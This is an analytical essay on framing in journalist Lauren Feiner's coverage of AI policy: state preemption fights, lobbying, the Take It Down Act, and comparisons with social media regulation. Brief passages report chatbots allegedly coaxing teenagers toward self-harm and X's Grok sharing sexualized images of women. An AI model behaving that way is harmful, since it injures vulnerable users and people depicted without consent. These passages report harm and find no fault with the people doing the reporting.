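# Recurring themes and framing in Lauren Feiner's AI policy journalism

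## What does Lauren Feiner report on, and how can themes be read from it?

Lauren Feiner is the senior policy reporter at The Verge, Vox Media's technology news site. She is based in Washington, D.C., and covers what governments do about technology companies. Her subjects include antitrust, privacy, children's online safety, the moderation of speech on social media, and artificial intelligence.

Before covering AI law, Feiner reported on older policy fights involving many of the same companies. According to Roush (2024), in *The Verge hires Feiner as senior policy reporter*, she joined the business news network CNBC in 2018 as a general technology reporter, later moved to technology policy there, and joined The Verge in early 2024. On her author page, Feiner says she spent five years at CNBC and lists the subjects she has covered, including the Google search antitrust trial, industry lobbying,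 Supreme Court cases about technology, and many attempts to pass laws on privacy, antitrust and content moderation (the rules by which platforms keep or remove what users post).

Her author page still gave the same title in mid-June 2026. No notice of a departure or new position has surfaced since, nor has any later article that certainly carries her byline. The Verge kept publishing about technology policy. RSS Parrot's *The Verge* (2026), an automated relay of the site's feed, has September headlines on AI in schools, for example, but it omits authors' names, so none of those stories can be attributed to Feiner.

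### A beat wider than AI

The Verge published ten full articles by Feiner (2026) between 19 May and 5 June 2026. They give a fair idea of her work in a typical week.

| Date | Headline | Tag | Part that AI plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* | AI | A law on sexual images covers AI-made ones |
| 19 May | *Democrats preview how they'd go after the Ticketmaster settlement if they regain power* | Antitrust | None |
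| 21 May | *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses to track you* | Neither | None |
| 21 May | *One of Meta's big legal reckonings just ended in a settlement* | Neither | None |
| 21 May | *States ask judge to break up Live Nation-Ticketmaster* | Antitrust | None |
| 22 May | *Google appeals search monopoly ruling, says it won business 'fair and square'* | Antitrust | Google objects to sharing search data with AI companies |
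| 1 June | *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* | Antitrust | A federal agency asks about competition in AI products |
| 2 June | *Trump signs executive order to review AI models before they're released* | AI | Government testing of new models |
| 3 June | *AI has a water problem — Google thinks it has a fix* | AI | Water use by data centers |
| 5 June | *New York lawmakers pass one-year ban on new data centers* | AI | Electricity, water and land for data centers |

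Four articles are tagged AI and four are tagged antitrust. Of the other two, one covers a school district's lawsuit against social media companies and one covers software that monitors employees.

A reader would learn very little about how Feiner presents AI regulation by counting tagged articles, because the tags are only a rough guide to what the articles cover. AI also matters in two of the antitrust stories, and in the Microsoft article Feiner writes that a case against the company could affect an AI industry in which a few firms are competing for market share. Of the four AI-tagged articles, two concern the resources that data centers consume, one concerns sexual deepfakes, and only the one on President Trump's executive order is about oversight of AI models themselves.

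Feiner covered a similar range of topics in other years. In 2024, Feiner wrote about the American Privacy Rights Act, a proposed national privacy law, and about a Supreme Court decision on whether the First Amendment protects how platforms curate their feeds. Later pieces cover the stalled ban on TikTok and a judge's finding that Meta is not a monopolist.

Feiner's stories on other subjects serve as a control for her AI coverage. In the New York article, she notes that Governor Kathy Hochul has until December to sign or veto the data center bill. In the article on Democrats and Ticketmaster, she explains that a judge must still review the Justice Department's settlement with Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation. She reports the next procedural step whatever the subject, so this habit in an AI story isn't evidence of a theme specific to AI. She also requests comment whatever the subject. For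 the article on employee monitoring, she approached all nine software companies that researchers had examined, then added one company's reply five days after publication.

### The terms of the dispute

Much of the American debate over AI law is about whether the states or the federal government should write it. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would let the federal government preempt state AI laws for three years. Obernolte's office described it as a discussion draft, meant to gather comments before a bill is formally introduced. A more drastic 2025 proposal in Congress, the state AI law moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years.

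Supporters of preemption usually argue that a patchwork of differing state laws burdens AI companies, so the country needs one national rule. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) quotes President Trump's November 2025 demand for a single federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." But state leaders fear losing the power to limit the technology's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The word "patchwork" therefore favors preemption, and a reporter who uses it as a plain description frames the issue differently from one who puts it in quotation marks or attributes it to a lobbyist.

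A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The executive order in Feiner's article of 2 June sets up a voluntary arrangement under which companies can share such models with the government up to 30 days before public release. One possible reason she gives for the order is Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only limited access to Mythos and said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities.

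### Quick posts and reported articles

Feiner writes two kinds of item for The Verge, and they deserve different weight. Quick posts are one paragraph long and often summarize another outlet's report. Reported articles are full-length stories with Feiner's own interviews, documents or requests for comment.

The Verge introduced quick posts in a 2022 redesign. Axios' *The Verge goes after Twitter with new redesign* (2022) reported that editor-in-chief Nilay Patel said the site was competing with Twitter rather than with the magazine *Wired*. The new homepage feed let staff point readers to work elsewhere and add a comment. The Verge called these items "microblogs" in its entry for the Online Journalism Awards. When the homepage changed again in 2026, Talking Biz News noted that they still run in the same chronological stream as full articles, so readers see both formats under the same byline.

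Feiner's item on the Great American AI Act, The Verge's *A new bipartisan framework could preempt state AI laws for three years* (2026), is typical and has only two sentences below the headline. She first credits Politico with the news that the 269-page draft is coming, then relays two lawmakers' case for a national standard from their Bloomberg Law opinion piece. She quotes no opponent, whereas Route Fifty opened its story on the same bill with anxious state lawmakers.

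Feiner's quick posts don't show whether she favors preemption. One could suggest that she does, but an earlier one, read alone, would suggest the opposite. That post, headlined *State lawmakers beg Congress to let them keep regulating AI*, rests on a statement from 280 state legislators who strongly opposed preemption. In each case she was relaying what one side had just put out, and a paragraph leaves little room for the other. A quick post does show that she, or an editor, thought the news worth mentioning.

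This matters because AI takes up a larger share of her quick posts than of her articles. Of the seven quick posts on her author page in mid-June 2026, six concern AI companies, chatbots, data centers or AI law. Three of the seven credit another outlet with the news. Anyone who treated all her items alike would base conclusions about her AI coverage largely on quick posts, its least substantial part.

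The division has exceptions. One of Feiner's quick posts is based on a letter about antitrust funding that 26 groups shared exclusively with The Verge. Another, from May 2026, includes two sentences of OpenAI's defense against a lawsuit over a mass shooting. Quick posts are also not always neutral in tone. When a federal cybersecurity agency gained access to Mythos, Feiner remarked that it was "just a little late."

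Reported articles also vary in how much original reporting they contain. For the Microsoft story, an anonymous industry source described letters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had sent to Microsoft's rivals. The Verge verified the document, Microsoft's spokesman answered several points, and William Kovacic, a former chair of the commission, explained what the questions might mean. The New York data center story is much closer to a long quick post. Most of it draws on public documents and other outlets, including *Politico* and *Bloomberg Government*, and The Verge's own contribution is one sentence from the governor's spokesperson: "The Governor will review the bill." Both meet the definition of a reported article, but the first is better evidence of framing because it required many more decisions about what to ask and whom to call.

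### Reading an article for its framing

Framing here means the choices of angle, order, wording and sources that shape what a reader thinks a story is about. In an article, a reader can check why this story was covered instead of another, what Feiner stresses in the opening, what she writes in her own voice, and whom she quotes.

Her article of 19 May on the Take It Down Act shows how this works. The act is a federal law against publishing sexual images, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent. The article marked the day platforms became legally required to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Feiner gives the new protection for victims one sentence, and in the next she turns to experts who warn that the law may do little for victims and could make censorship easier. Statements of support from Snap, Meta and TikTok come later. The longest stretch of quotation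 is from Mary Anne Franks, a skeptic about how the government will enforce the law and president of a group that campaigns against image-based abuse.

The opening stresses the risks of the law, and Feiner's choice of sources reinforces that emphasis. She quotes Franks's fear that the law will be a "paper tiger" against the worst companies. But she states without attribution that takedown laws can push companies to remove lawful material as a precaution, and that this one could become a weapon against the president's political enemies. Because Feiner makes these claims in her own voice, they are evidence of her own views in a way that the quotation is not.

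Feiner structures the whole article around the worry about censorship, but a quick post on the same law from the week before gives it only one clause, attributed to "critics." A reader who saw only the post would take the censorship theme for a token mention of the opposing view.

Attribution can change from one paragraph to the next, so readers have to check whose claim each sentence reports. In the article on the executive order, Feiner reports the White House's view that American AI has succeeded partly because the government refused to burden it with regulation. Further down, she writes in her own voice that until recently the administration "downplayed safety concerns."

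Headlines, subheadings and pull quotes are primarily evidence about The Verge, and are evidence about Feiner only where her text agrees with them. In most newsrooms, editors write headlines or at least change them. At the end of 2025, The Verge employed a senior tech and policy editor, a senior copy editor and a specialist in search traffic, but its published articles don't show which of them worked on each piece. The words "dangerous" and "messy" appear at the top of the Take It Down article, but Feiner uses neither in the text. The headline on the executive order describes a plan "to review AI models before they're released," which sounds like an obligation, while she makes clear in her first sentence that the scheme is voluntary.

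House style also affects the text. The Verge prides itself on personality and humor, and its staff express their judgments more openly than wire reporters do. A wry aside from Feiner may reflect the site as much as her, and the best check is whether the same judgment appears in several articles on different events.

Feiner's colleagues also cover AI policy, which makes it harder to infer themes from her choice of stories. When The Verge hired Hayden Field as senior AI reporter, it assigned her to lead coverage of the biggest AI companies and to report on how regulators respond to them. Another colleague, Tina Nguyen, wrote the site's analysis of a leaked executive order on state AI laws. If Feiner has no long article on an AI dispute, most likely a colleague covered it.

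Events also determine some of what she covers. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) counts the executive order and export controls that hit Anthropic among that month's defining developments. Any policy reporter in Washington would have covered the order. A story that few others pursued, such as the contents of the Microsoft letters, is better evidence of her interests.

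The articles available for study lean toward 2025 and 2026, and the ten in the June feed span less than three weeks, so they are not a random sample of her eight years of work. They can show that a theme recurs across separate events, but any estimate of how much of her reporting it occupies would be a guess.

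## How does she portray Congress, the states and industry lobbying?

Feiner's fullest account of the fight over state AI laws, *A ban on state AI laws could smash Big Tech's legal guardrails*, ran in The Verge in June 2025. The House of Representatives had passed a plain ten-year ban on such laws as part of President Trump's budget package. Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee had just kept the ban in their version, but made obeying it a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Feiner notes that the Senate text, unlike the House text, also covered state criminal laws.

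### The consumer protections at risk

Most of the article is about which state laws the moratorium would stop. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman whose district includes Silicon Valley, told Feiner that the House text could block state rules on social media companies, rent discrimination by algorithms and deepfakes that mislead voters. Jonathan Walter, an adviser at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said the language on automated decision-making was so broad that nobody could be sure which laws it affected. He thought it might cover facial recognition accuracy standards in states such as Colorado and Washington, and parts of several states' privacy laws.

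Feiner also draws on an analysis from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) examines state laws in five areas, including children's online safety and governments' own use of AI, and assesses how likely the moratorium was to void each one. Feiner cites one of the group's examples, a New York law on addictive social media feeds, and writes that the moratorium could void it unintentionally.

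Her caution about the ban's scope was justified. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that criticized the ban, was also unsure whether it would mainly affect laws aimed at AI developers or extend to laws against people who spread deepfakes.

Feiner gives the moratorium's supporters much less room than its critics. She spends half a sentence on their reply that it would affect fewer laws than critics feared. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen then answers that any competent Big Tech attorney would argue the opposite. Feiner doesn't quote the provision's definitions or exceptions, so readers have little basis for deciding who is right.

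Feiner quotes four opponents of the moratorium by name, along with two letters opposing it, one from California Democrats in the House and one from more than 250 state lawmakers. She quotes no supporter directly. Khanna appears in four passages, and the article ends with his words.

Her wording sometimes leans the same way. She attributes the patchwork argument to Republicans who support the moratorium instead of stating it in her own voice. But when she describes SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, she writes in her own voice that it was meant to create "safety guardrails", and says that "industry players dub" such laws "overzealous". She writes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill after "an intense pressure campaign by OpenAI and others" but doesn't give his reasons.

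Feiner had a good journalistic reason to concentrate on the risks, because the House had passed the moratorium as a short provision in an enormous budget bill and some members hadn't noticed it. She reports that Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a close Trump ally, said she would have voted against the whole bill had she known the moratorium was there. Feiner's coverage was useful in telling readers what such a clause might do, though it left the argument for the clause underdeveloped.

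### The case for a national standard

That argument is stronger than the article suggests. AI companies generally offer the same model in every state. If states require models to pass different tests, a company has to keep several versions or build to the strictest rule. Building to the strictest rule in effect lets one state's legislature set policy for people who can't vote in its elections. The costs of following many sets of rules also fall hardest on small companies, which have fewer lawyers.

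In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that many states were about to import European-style regulation, and that getting national policy wrong could hurt small businesses, economic growth and national security. *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, opposed the moratorium but conceded that regulations in California and Colorado were particularly bad for "Little Tech".

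Feiner includes only parts of the case against state AI laws. She reports that companies fear getting "bogged down" and falling behind China, and that Khanna accepts that some state rules are poorly written. She doesn't include a start-up's view or show two state laws that conflict. Her only example of supposed overreach is SB 1047, which never took effect.

However, these are arguments for a national standard, and the moratorium didn't contain one. The Brennan Center pointed out that when Congress had overridden state laws in other fields, it had replaced them with federal rules, while the moratorium offered no replacement. Feiner makes the same distinction in her second paragraph, where opponents warn that companies could escape state rules with no promise of federal ones. Her framing holds up well on this point, because a reader could favor a national standard and still reject the moratorium.

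Khanna added that if states couldn't legislate for a decade, Congress would feel little pressure to pass laws. The state lawmakers argued instead that states could respond to new technology faster than Congress and should be free to experiment. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified this as the central disagreement between supporters of preemption, who think a tangle of rules will slow innovation, and opponents, who think experimentation is worth more than uniformity when the technology changes so quickly.

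### From the Senate vote to the Obernolte-Trahan draft

Later in June 2025, Feiner wrote a quick post reporting that the official who interprets the Senate's rules had allowed the moratorium to stay in the budget bill. Bills of this kind can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule restricts what they may contain. Feiner, crediting Politico, wrote that the decision "slashes opponents' hope" of getting the moratorium excluded. She explained the rule clearly, but again described the news by what it meant for opponents.

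The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Tina Nguyen, not Feiner, wrote The Verge's story on the vote, *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws*. Nguyen described a last-minute compromise between Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and spared state laws on children's online safety and on people's names and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the compromise after a day of attacks from the populist right. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), she said states needed to keep their powers until Congress had passed laws such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and a privacy framework.

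Nguyen's story shows a Republican split that is barely visible in Feiner's June article. Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Susan Collins also opposed the provision, and 37 state attorneys general and 17 governors wrote to the Senate's leader against it. Some of this happened after Feiner's article appeared, but the Heritage commentary cites a letter from 40 attorneys general of both parties against the House version, so not all of the broad opposition came late. Greene is the only Republican opponent Feiner names, which makes the dispute look more partisan than it was.

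The lopsided vote didn't mean that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI indefinitely. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, argued that it failed because of how its backers wrote it to fit the budget rules. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who sponsored the winning amendment with Blackburn, also wanted a federal framework. She said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the result would let senators work on one together.

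Three weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended withholding some AI-related federal money from states with burdensome AI rules. In *Trump unveils his plan to put AI in everything*, Feiner wrote, in her own voice, that this was "effectively resurrecting a failed congressional AI law moratorium." That is only partly right. The plan did resemble the Senate version, which also worked through funding, but it left agencies discretion over the money and set no ten-year term. It also said Washington should "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws". Feiner's article omits that line, though *Breaking down Trump’s big gift to the AI industry*, a Verge explainer she wrote with three colleagues, quotes it. The Carnegie Endowment called the proposal a more limited version of preemption, which seems more accurate.

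In November 2025, Congress considered attaching preemption to a must-pass bill. In a post on the 280 state lawmakers who objected, Feiner quotes their warning that a freeze would "stifle needed innovation in policy design". She links to their letter on ARI's website and to a running list of opponents, but offers no equivalent list of supporters.

The Verge obtained a draft White House executive order against state AI laws. Nguyen wrote the main story, which described a task force under the attorney general whose only job would be to challenge those laws. Feiner wrote a quick post about Republican doubts. She quoted Jay Obernolte, who supports preemption, telling Punchbowl News that he didn't think the executive branch had the authority to impose it on states. She separated the question of whether national rules should replace state ones from the question of whether a president can make that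 happen without Congress, which people often confuse.

Axios reported that Congress left preemption out of the annual defense bill that December, despite intense pressure from Trump and the tech industry. Trump then signed an order that, according to Fortune (2026), created the task force, told the Commerce Department to list problematic state rules and threatened some grants to states with AI laws. The White House said it wouldn't target state laws against fraud or laws protecting consumers and children. Because the order relied on lawsuits and funding threats, Obernolte's objection that a binding national rule had to come from Congress still applied.

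Obernolte made his own attempt in June 2026, when he released a draft with Lori Trahan. Feiner's post on it reports their argument that a national standard was necessary to extend protections across state lines, a case for preemption that was missing from her article a year earlier. On that view, state laws are inadequate because they leave out people in states that haven't passed any. The draft weakly supports Khanna's prediction about pressure. It appeared while states were still free to legislate and were doing so, but it is only a discussion draft and may never become law.

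### States as lawmakers

In Feiner's coverage, new AI rules come from the states. In a 2026 post, she reports that Illinois was close to requiring independent audits and whistleblower protections at AI companies. Crediting NBC News, she writes that these requirements "go beyond" recent AI safety laws in New York and California. In another post, she covers a New York law that makes businesses disclose when they use personal data to set prices.

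Both sides of the preemption debate could cite Feiner's Illinois post. She writes that the state's rules "go beyond" the others, which frames the audits as a step further than other states had gone. A lobbyist for preemption could instead stress that the rules differ, and cite the audits as proof that companies face a growing patchwork of state laws. Feiner also mentions that the three laws contain similar protections, which weakens the lobbyist's point.

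Her longest recent story on state action is about New York's one-year data center ban. The bill would stop new data centers with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts while the state's environmental agency studies their use of electricity, water and land. Companies planning one would have to hold and pay for a public hearing at least three months before approval. To show what is at stake, Feiner reports that the state's grid operator was reviewing 24 proposals totaling more than 9,000 megawatts.

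She presents the ban as a response to public opinion, citing surveys in which most Americans oppose data centers in their communities. Near the end, she gives the industry's side through Stacey Sikes of the Long Island Association, a business group, who told Politico that a blanket ban would damage the economy and that the state should judge projects case by case. By contrast, she included no specific argument from a named supporter of the 2025 moratorium.

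The New York bill is a poor test of the patchwork argument because a company that can't build there can build in another state without changing its product. A state rule on how models behave, however, may force the company to change its product everywhere.

Feiner portrays states as divided over how much to regulate. She reports that Maine's legislature passed a longer data center ban in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because it lacked an exemption for a project already planned. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, which his own legislature had passed.

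The Feiner items discussed here end in June 2026, but states continued to pursue AI legislation after that. MultiState's *Weekly Updates* (2026), from a firm that tracks state legislation, said in November that Democratic gains in that month's elections would probably lead to stronger state AI safety laws. Texas lawmakers had already filed more than 30 AI-related bills for 2027, including proposals for data center moratoriums.

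### How she covers lobbying

The June 2025 article is about what Big Tech might gain, but OpenAI is the only company Feiner names as fighting AI rules. She gives competition with China as the company's reason and notes in passing that its chief executive, Sam Altman, once called for regulation.

OpenAI was a fair choice, but Feiner's article gives an incomplete picture of who wanted the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority for major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, neither of which Feiner mentions. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) attributed the December order to months of lobbying led by OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

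Even "Big Tech" is too narrow a label for the lobby. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce hired 91 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than Microsoft (63) or Meta (55). Only 30% of all AI lobbyists worked for software and services companies, and the rest worked for industries such as health care, finance and defense. Public Citizen is a party to the dispute and employs Branch, one of Feiner's sources. Still, the 30 biggest lobbying entities in its count were all corporations or their trade groups. That imbalance is a reason to seek out critics, who have less access to lawmakers, but it doesn't show whether the industry's argument is correct.

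Feiner doesn't always report the industry's reasons for its positions. In a post on Minnesota's warning labels for social media, she quotes Kathleen Farley of the trade group Chamber of Progress, who called the law a clear First Amendment violation that would cost the state millions to defend. In a 2026 post on KOSA, Feiner says only that "major tech groups maintain opposition", without naming them or explaining why. When Altman reportedly proposed that the government take a stake in OpenAI, she reported his stated aim of spreading AI's economic benefits but didn't discuss what the company might gain.

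The Action Plan explainer handles this better because it gives readers both the industry's interest and its argument. It notes that the plan's most enthusiastic supporters were industry groups, and that looser rules would benefit the companies they represent. It then quotes Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice on why he preferred Trump's approach to Biden's. The explainer has four authors, though, so the passage can't count as evidence of Feiner's own habits.

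The Verge's *How the MAGA goon squad became tech lobbyists* also describes her August 2025 report on a less obvious form of influence: AI companies offering chatbots to federal agencies for as little as $1 a year. The low prices could attract agencies that later find the service too valuable to give up, and The Verge also called the offers "a political power play."

None of Feiner's items discussed here names the political committees that spend money on AI policy, even though they are large. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, which tech executives and investors fund, had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026. On the other side, Public First Action, an AI safety advocacy nonprofit with ties to three political committees, had received $20 million from Anthropic. Feiner probably doesn't mention these committees because Nguyen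 covers them in her column at The Verge. Nguyen also wrote the site's June 2026 article on the industry's push for preemption, according to PulseAugur's *Big Tech lobbies for preemptive federal AI regulation*.

Suspicion of corporate influence also appears in Feiner's stories on other subjects. In her May 2026 article on Ticketmaster, Democrats accuse the Justice Department of settling because of corruption. Feiner attributes that charge to the lawmakers and includes a statement from the company, Live Nation. She was less careful with SB 1047, describing a "pressure campaign" in her own words and including no response from OpenAI.

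### Disagreement or inaction?

Feiner doesn't use the word "gridlock" to describe Congress in the June 2025 article. She comes closest in her May 2026 story on workplace monitoring, where she writes, "The US still doesn't have a national comprehensive data privacy law for consumers". The statement is accurate, and only "still" hints at impatience. The researchers she interviewed wanted officials to see whether existing state privacy laws could protect workers, so on this issue too, states had acted where Congress hadn't.

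Inaction is a fair description of Congress's record on privacy, but it fits the AI fight less well. The House voted for the moratorium 215 to 214, the Senate voted it down, and Congress then kept preemption out of the defense bill. Those last two decisions were successes for anyone who wanted to protect state laws.

Congress has failed to pass a national standard mainly because of gridlock over what it should contain. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for uniform rules that would shield AI developers from lawsuits, but Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that a lack of consensus could doom the effort. During the defense bill debate, the Institute for Law & AI had explained that supporters needed 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and that industry and its critics might not be able to agree on any deal. Jung, writing for the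 Washington Legal Foundation (2026), similarly argued that preemption would require compromise between the parties.

Other bills stall before reaching that stage. When Senator Adam Schiff proposed protecting energy consumers from costs related to data centers, Feiner noted that he had no co-sponsors yet, even though the issue had become central to many elections. But Congress does sometimes pass bills, as it did with the Take It Down Act in 2025.

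## Does she present AI as a repeat of the failure to regulate social media?

Senators were comparing AI with social media before Feiner joined The Verge. On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman testified to Congress for the first time, before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Blumenthal said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and must act on AI before the risks become real, according to the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). He blamed that failure for online predators, toxic content and dangers to children.

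Blumenthal said he and his colleagues were still trying to deal with those dangers through KOSA. He also called Section 230, which shields online platforms from most liability for what users post, a mistake Congress shouldn't repeat. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said it had just passed four bills on the abuse of children on social media, an issue that had waited almost two decades. He added that the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down.

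Several outlets repeated the comparison. Courthouse News opened its report with it, and Axios (2023) put "social media regrets" first among the hearing's themes. The Office of Senator Alex Padilla's *Padilla Raises Inclusivity Concerns at Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* quotes another Democrat who was "deeply concerned about repeating social media's failure". The Verge also quoted Blumenthal, but Feiner was still at CNBC then. Reporters who repeated the comparison that week were mostly describing what senators had said.

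### The CNBC follow-up

Three days later, CNBC (2023) published a follow-up that set the senators' comparison against the views of AI experts. The article contains a useful case against the comparison and would be good evidence of how Feiner handles it, but it can't count as evidence about her because her authorship is unconfirmed. Neither a republished full text nor the summary in DP Tribune's *After OpenAI hearing, A.I. experts urge Congress to listen* (2023) has a byline, and Roush confirms only that Feiner worked for CNBC at the time.

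Senators were surprised that AI executives asked for regulation, but the experts were not. Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor, told CNBC that Facebook had used this strategy for years, saying it was ready for regulation and then lobbying for the opposite. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, wanted lawmakers to look at the substance of the proposed rules. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face thought the new AI agency Altman had suggested would slow regulation.

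MediaWell pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called for more regulation of his industry before Altman did, at his first congressional hearing in 2018. But Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) noted that technology companies had previously asked for rules after their products caused controversy, while some AI companies were asking much earlier.

Altman's later statements support the experts' skepticism. In 2023 he proposed a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. By May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), his testimony was "worlds away" from that, and he urged the country to keep doing what had worked and avoid a "silly mistake". He hasn't rejected all regulation, however. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he says he expected Congress to create a "basic framework" after the 2023 hearing.

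The experts also wanted Congress to hear from more people outside the industry. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings in the series and found that senators often repeated the industry's claims about AI's benefits but left out the industry's caveats. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, which seems too strong, since the 21 witnesses included several professors, media executives and New Hampshire's secretary of state. Mitchell herself testified at the final hearing.

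### How often the comparison appears

A comparison between AI and social media in Feiner's work could come from a source or from Feiner herself. Readers might also see a likeness simply because she covers both subjects.

In the ten articles from May and June 2026, neither Feiner nor anyone she quotes compares AI with the failure to regulate social media. The comparison is also absent from 25 of her quick posts, dated January 2024, late 2025, and May and June 2026. The subject matter itself suggests a likeness in one of the articles, on the Take It Down Act, and in three of the posts, on OpenAI's support for KOSA, New York's bill on companion chatbots, and a lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a shooting.

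These counts are weak evidence that she avoids the comparison. Most of the ten articles aren't mainly about AI, and nine of the 25 posts come from a single hearing about social media. Her earlier reports on AI policy would be better evidence. Prowly, a database of journalists, lists some of her CNBC headlines from autumn 2023, including four on AI policy and four on protecting children online. One is about President Biden's AI executive order, and another is about a lawsuit against Meta by 42 attorneys general. She covered both subjects in the same months, but the headlines don't show whether she connected them.

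### From social media to chatbots

Feiner's coverage of AI most resembles her coverage of social media when children are involved. In January 2024 she reported live from a Senate hearing with Zuckerberg and the heads of TikTok, Snap, X and Discord. She described rows of advocates holding photographs of children, and young people in shirts that read "I'm worth more than $270". The figure was Meta executives' estimate of a teenage user's lifetime value, according to internal emails that Senator Marsha Blackburn cited. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he would apologize to the families, Zuckerberg stood and turned around to do so.

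Her posts also include the companies' answers. When Senator Ted Cruz demanded to know why Instagram let users click past a warning about child sexual abuse material, she reported Zuckerberg's reply that the warnings were sometimes wrong. She remarked that the audience's applause for the senators was more typical of a political debate than of lawmaking. None of these posts mentions AI.

An AI company later became involved in the same dispute through KOSA. The bill's core is a duty of care, which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to protect minors from certain harms. In late 2025 Feiner reported that more than 100 parents whose children had died after online harms wanted the Senate to advance the bill because they feared the House would weaken this duty. In another post, she called the duty "controversial" and said the House planned to require procedures for reducing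 harm instead.

When OpenAI endorsed KOSA in May 2026, Feiner noted that it was joining Snap and Microsoft. She didn't explain why OpenAI supported the bill or whether ChatGPT would have to change if it passed. Those details would have helped readers judge whether OpenAI was giving anything up by endorsing the bill, and Broussard's criticism of Facebook depends on the same question.

New York's legislature went further in June 2026 and passed a bill aimed at chatbots themselves. Feiner wrote that it would restrict companies from letting teenagers use chatbots that suggest they are human. She presented the bill as following lawsuits, some of them settled, that alleged chatbots had coaxed teenagers toward suicide or self-harm. The bill still needed Governor Hochul's signature.

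Social media companies were facing similar allegations in court. On 21 May Feiner reported that Meta had settled with a Kentucky school district that wanted payment for the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems. Meta had already lost two trials over its effects on teenagers, and the district's lawyers said 1,200 other districts had cases waiting. Feiner explained that early trials help both sides decide what the remaining cases are worth. She doesn't draw the obvious parallel with chatbots.

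### The dangers of a rule

Feiner's most detailed article on an AI harm familiar from social media, *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here*, is about a law that Congress did pass, the Take It Down Act. The article covers the law's two main parts, a criminal ban that took effect when President Trump signed it in May 2025 and a 48-hour removal rule that took effect a year later. The rule also applies to any identical copies a platform knows of. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule, and each violation can cost a company more than $53,000.

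Meta, Microsoft, Google, TikTok, Snap and X all supported the bill. Feiner points out that X's support is odd given its record, citing a *New York Times* analysis that found X's chatbot, Grok, had shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days.

Mary Anne Franks, who campaigns against image-based abuse, finds the industry's support suspicious. Technology companies usually attack new rules as a burden on free speech, and she fears they accept this one because they know the government won't use it against them. Like the experts CNBC interviewed in 2023, she doesn't take a company's support for regulation as proof of good intentions.

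Franks also fears that the government will enforce the law against its critics. She told Feiner that officials might target unpopular platforms such as Wikipedia, or use the law as a pretext to suppress educational material about gender identity and sexual orientation. Feiner supports the worry about selective enforcement by citing Trump's remark that he would "use that bill for myself". She adds that X's then chief executive attended the signing ceremony while Elon Musk, the company's owner, was working for the administration.

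This evidence shows why somemight distrust the administration, but not that it has enforced the law selectively, which could hardly have happened yet because the removal rule took effect the day the article appeared. Feiner is careful to write that the law "could" become a weapon.

Others had raised the same concern a year earlier. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) called the law "a weapon of mass censorship" while accepting that these images do serious harm. At The Verge, Robertson's *The Take It Down Act isn't a law, it's a weapon* had argued that a corrupt administration had no reason to make Big Tech obey the law. Feiner's emphasis may therefore partly reflect her outlet's existing view. But she also cites warnings about the removal rule from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and Public Knowledge. Cato is libertarian and Public Knowledge usually favors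 stronger technology regulation, so the worry about speech extends well beyond Trump's opponents.

Feiner gives less attention to the case for the law. TIME (2025) reported that it passed the House 409 to 2, and that some advocates considered it a model of how Congress should respond to people who have been harmed. Cruz, its lead sponsor in the Senate, said quick removal would spare victims repeated trauma. Feiner quotes companies that support the law but no sponsor or survivor. A survivor could have explained what a 48-hour deadline means to someone whose images are spreading.

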